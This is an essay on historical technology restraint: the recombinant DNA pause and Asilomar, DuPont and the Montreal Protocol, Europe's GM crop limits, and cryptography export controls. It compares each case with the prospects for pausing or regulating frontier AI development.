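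On 26 July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. In February 1975, after a seven-month pause, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of this work under safety rules that depended on the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in late 1978.

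Herzog and Parson (2016) report in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* that all researchers observed the pause, although some thought it unnecessary. Scientists had a selfish reason to comply, since careful behaviour might spare them tighter rules written by outsiders. The pause was also short and narrow, and no company had a product that it would delay.

By the end of 2001, Stanford and the University of California had earned $255 million from the basic patents on gene cloning, and companies that licensed them had sold more than $35 billion worth of products. But in 1974 those profits were a distant prospect. Stanford applied for the patents that November on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. The pause was still in effect, but it had stopped only some experiments, not efforts to own the results. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins,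 and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the application embarrassed Stanford's own biochemists, who were asking everyone else to go slowly. In April 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell medicines made by engineered bacteria.

One rival, the Soviet Union, ignored the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of earlier limits on science, says that Soviet scientists carried out such experiments during the pause. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to use genetic engineering for weapons to about 1972. The Soviet documents are still secret, so it is hard to know how much the scientists achieved in those months.

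A treaty banning biological weapons came into force in March 1975, but the Soviet programme continued until the early 1990s. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) notes that US and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspections from an earlier British draft. Western biologists could still pause their work because Soviet biology was backward and posed no commercial threat, but their restraint did nothing about the most dangerous use of the technology.

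### What the rules did to the race for insulin

After Asilomar, several groups raced to make human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. Outsiders learned of it only through rumours. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

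The rules also changed who won the race to make insulin in bacteria. The strictest ones applied to natural human genes, so Genentech built an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. By September 1978 its bacteria were making insulin. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, a founder of the rival company Biogen, had to take some of his experiments to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Yi argues that Genentech might not have won without Asilomar.

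Private companies didn't have to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research, because they took no NIH money. Most complied anyway, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). Some cities added binding rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 and then passed the strictest local law in the country.

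Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the city's rules were known and the political fight there was over. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 worried residents came to discuss the plan, the city refused a permit, and the company settled in Cambridge in 1982. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules clearly didn't ruin the industry, but they explain only part of this success, since the two universities would have attracted companies in any case and several Californian firms did move to avoid regulation.

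In hindsight, the scientists overestimated the danger. Berg (1995), writing with the biologist Maxine Singer, counted millions of experiments and no documented harm to public health. Nobody could have known this in 1974, so it does not make the pause a mistake. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the choice between learning by using a technology, which may do irreversible harm, and learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves harmful. The biologists did both, pausing while they wrote the rules and then loosening them as experiments went well.

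### Why DuPont gave up a profitable product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

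Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later replaced this target with a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, making about a quarter of the world's supply. It earned roughly $600 million a year from them, about 2% of its revenue. DuPont had fought regulation for more than a decade. It had researched substitutes in the 1970s but cut back around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs were legal.

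In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs, and it had good commercial reasons to do so. Congress or the courts might have forced American companies to cut back while their European competitors carried on, so a rule that covered everyone was safer. CFCs had also become a commodity that many companies could make, whereas a company could patent the substitutes and charge more for them. The substitutes had lacked a market until the Montreal Protocol created one.

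DuPont decided to stop making CFCs because of the science as well as the business opportunity. In early March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated areas, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

The US government had an even stronger reason to act. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the long-run costs and benefits to the United States, with most of the benefits coming from preventing skin cancer deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

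| | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US cuts alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
| All countries follow the protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |

On these figures, cutting CFCs unilaterally was worth about 65 times its cost to the United States. Restraint was therefore its best choice whatever other countries did, so it never faced a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs. The estimates cover more than a century and depend heavily on the value assigned to a life, but they would have to be very far off to reverse that conclusion.

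### How the treaty brought in everyone else

Other countries had less to gain from acting early. A country that stayed out could keep using cheap CFCs and might draw factories from countries that had joined. The protocol's trade rules made staying out much less attractive. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

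The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, so each country that joined gave others more reason to join. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators, and switching to a CFC substitute would cost it $30 million a year. If members buy 20% of its exports, staying out costs it $20 million a year, so it stays out. If they buy 60%, staying out costs it $60 million, so it does better to join. The drafters also made the treaty take effect only once countries with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so members made up most of the market from the start.

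South Korea, which exported many products that used CFCs, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the rules anyway to protect its exports.

China and India needed a different incentive. Their large populations were just beginning to buy refrigerators, and both countries objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The protocol already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

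Cheating on the CFC ban was possible but hard to hide indefinitely, because CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The increase had gone unnoticed for about six years, but the delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly.

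Countries have restricted ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol for more than 35 years. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Europe's refusal to grow modified crops

Europe restricted genetically modified (GM) crops although its main competitors did not. Farmers in the United States began planting them widely in the late 1990s. In June 1999, twelve EU member states said they would suspend new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, tracing and labelling. Together they had enough votes to block them. Approvals resumed in 2004, but several countries continued to ban cultivation. Since 2015, EU law has let each country opt out of growing GM crops without proving them dangerous, and more than half did so at the first opportunity. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, grows commercially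 in the EU, mostly in Spain.

Seed companies lost the most. Some of the largest, such as Monsanto, were American, but European companies lost too. Lheureux and colleagues surveyed European research organisations for the European Commission in 2003 and found that 61% of the private companies that replied had cancelled GM research in the previous four years. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

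European farmers also gave up some income. *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (Park et al., 2011) estimated that growing GM crops wherever they were useful would raise farmers' margins by €443 million to €929 million a year. That was about €1 to €2 per person in the EU, and less than 0.01% of its GDP. The estimate leaves out lost research and seed companies' profits, so the full cost was larger, though still small enough for voters to ignore.

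In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Europe's suspension of approvals for genetically modified (GM) crops. American officials said the suspension cost their farmers about $300 million a year in lost maize exports. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval at all. The EU settled with Canada and Argentina and kept approving imports, but most of its members still didn't allow cultivation. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 and then suspended the request.

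Europe's restrictions on growing genetically modified crops show that a large economy can accept a competitive disadvantage for decades, even under pressure from its most powerful ally. But Europe easily limited the disadvantage by continuing to import soybeans for animal feed, many of them genetically modified. Its livestock farmers therefore still benefited from crops that its arable farmers could not grow.

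Enforcement was fairly easy too, because laboratories can test seeds and shipments for known modifications. When traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American exports in 2006, Europe imposed strict tests and American farmers lost sales. Bayer, whose subsidiary had developed the rice, later agreed to pay the farmers up to $750 million.

It is much less clear that the restrictions made anyone safer. Scientific reviews have repeatedly found that GM crops are about as risky as conventional ones. Herzog and Parson point out that opponents also distrusted agribusiness and the EU's expert assessors, so more evidence about health was unlikely to settle the argument. They suggest that the suspension may have reduced the conflict mainly by exhausting both sides.

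### Whether these are convenient examples

People who want to slow AI naturally pick cases in which restraint succeeded. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment and says that many need much more analysis. Even if all of them were confirmed, they would not be enough to calculate how often restraint succeeds, because the rate depends on the total they are compared with. It would be 80% if people had seriously tried to restrain 200 technologies, but 1% if the total were 16,000 technologies that someone had good reason to restrain.

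Histories of technology can understate restraint as well as overstate it. Maas points out that the dangerous weapons states built are well known, while those they decided against are largely forgotten. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But some of his examples are doubtful because they may mistake technical limits for restraint. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to cultural preferences, when poor batteries could explain much of it.

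The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. DuPont's withdrawal from CFCs would probably not qualify, since the company expected to profit from the substitutes. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and GM crops only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

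AI Impacts has investigated three other technologies: nuclear power, engineering the climate to offset global warming, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, yet safety rules there have made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. The group's biggest doubt about its cases is that no single company could have captured most of the benefits. For example, an electricity company doesn't get paid for the lives that cleaner air saves. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

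Restraint has also failed, as it did with cryptography. The US government classified cryptography as a munition in 1954 and required a licence to export it. By the 1990s, banks and online shops needed strong encryption, programmers were printing the algorithms on T-shirts, and a federal court had ruled that source code was protected speech. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. *Restricting dangerous research* concludes that a country can hardly stop ideas from spreading abroad. Of the cases here, cryptography is the closest to AI in how badly businesses wanted it and how little it cost to copy.

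A common worry is that restricted research will move elsewhere, and it sometimes does, as Gilbert's trip to Britain and BASF's move to North Carolina show. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* therefore overstates its case when it argues that this has not happened with other technologies. But neither move made the restrictions pointless. The NIH rules still governed most American laboratories, and Europe still grew almost no GM crops.

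### What frontier AI has in common with them

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profits at stake when restraint began** | Large but distant | A small part of big companies' sales | Modest, many of them foreign | Most of some labs' expected value |
| **Did rivals stop?** | Scientists did, the Soviet military didn't | Yes, over several years | No | No |
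| **Could outsiders see breaches?** | Rarely | Yes, in the air | Yes, by testing seeds | Large computing projects, perhaps; better algorithms, hardly |
| **Substitute** | Artificial genes, for some uses | Yes, and more expensive to buy | Conventional crops and GM imports | Existing models, for many uses |
| **Trade pressure** | None | On countries that stayed out | On Europe, to end its restrictions | Chip controls, but not tied to restraint |

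In both the recombinant DNA pause and *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, the people doing the work raised the alarm. But Berg's colleagues could stop their experiments without putting anyone's business at risk. Frontier labs owe huge sums for compute, and many of the researchers who would have to stop own shares in their employers. If AI resembles genetic engineering, a pause would have been easiest before investors became involved.

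The biologists at Asilomar could also learn from small mistakes. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most technologies grows with the amount in use (two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one), whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Labs could use the biologists' pause-and-test method only while their models were too weak to do that kind of damage.

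Like CFC production, frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies that depend on something governments can withhold, which makes restraint easier to enforce. Governments could use access to advanced chips as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol used access to the refrigerator market. That leverage may not last. *The Closing Window* warns that smaller countries are rapidly acquiring chips and that researchers keep finding better ways to train models across scattered data centres.

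A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining and obeying the rules, and poorer countries were paid to do so. China, by contrast, faces American chip controls however carefully its labs behave, and no one has offered to lift them in exchange for a slowdown. The controls may limit what China can build, but they give it no reason to join an agreement. To copy the protocol, the United States would have to offer chips or access to advanced AI to countries that accepted inspections. That would put its lead of only a few months at risk, because China could use the chips to narrow it if it later broke the agreement.

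AI also lacks other conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. DuPont could sell its customers a substitute for CFCs, usually at a higher price, whereas a lab that cancels its next model has only its existing ones to sell. The US government believed that cutting CFCs would be worth many times what it cost, even if no other country did the same, while experts still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. The world could also tolerate taking six years to notice illegal CFCs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an AI agreement would hold only while each country still had time to respond to a secret advance.

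Europe's restrictions on growing GM crops are a better guide to what one country might do alone. A country with no leading lab could restrict frontier research for years and keep using foreign models, much as European farmers feed their animals imported GM soybeans. The United States would give up far more by restricting its research, and it could not import better models from a rival it did not trust. Europe's restrictions also did little to slow the spread of GM crops elsewhere, and no country's security depended on having the best ones.
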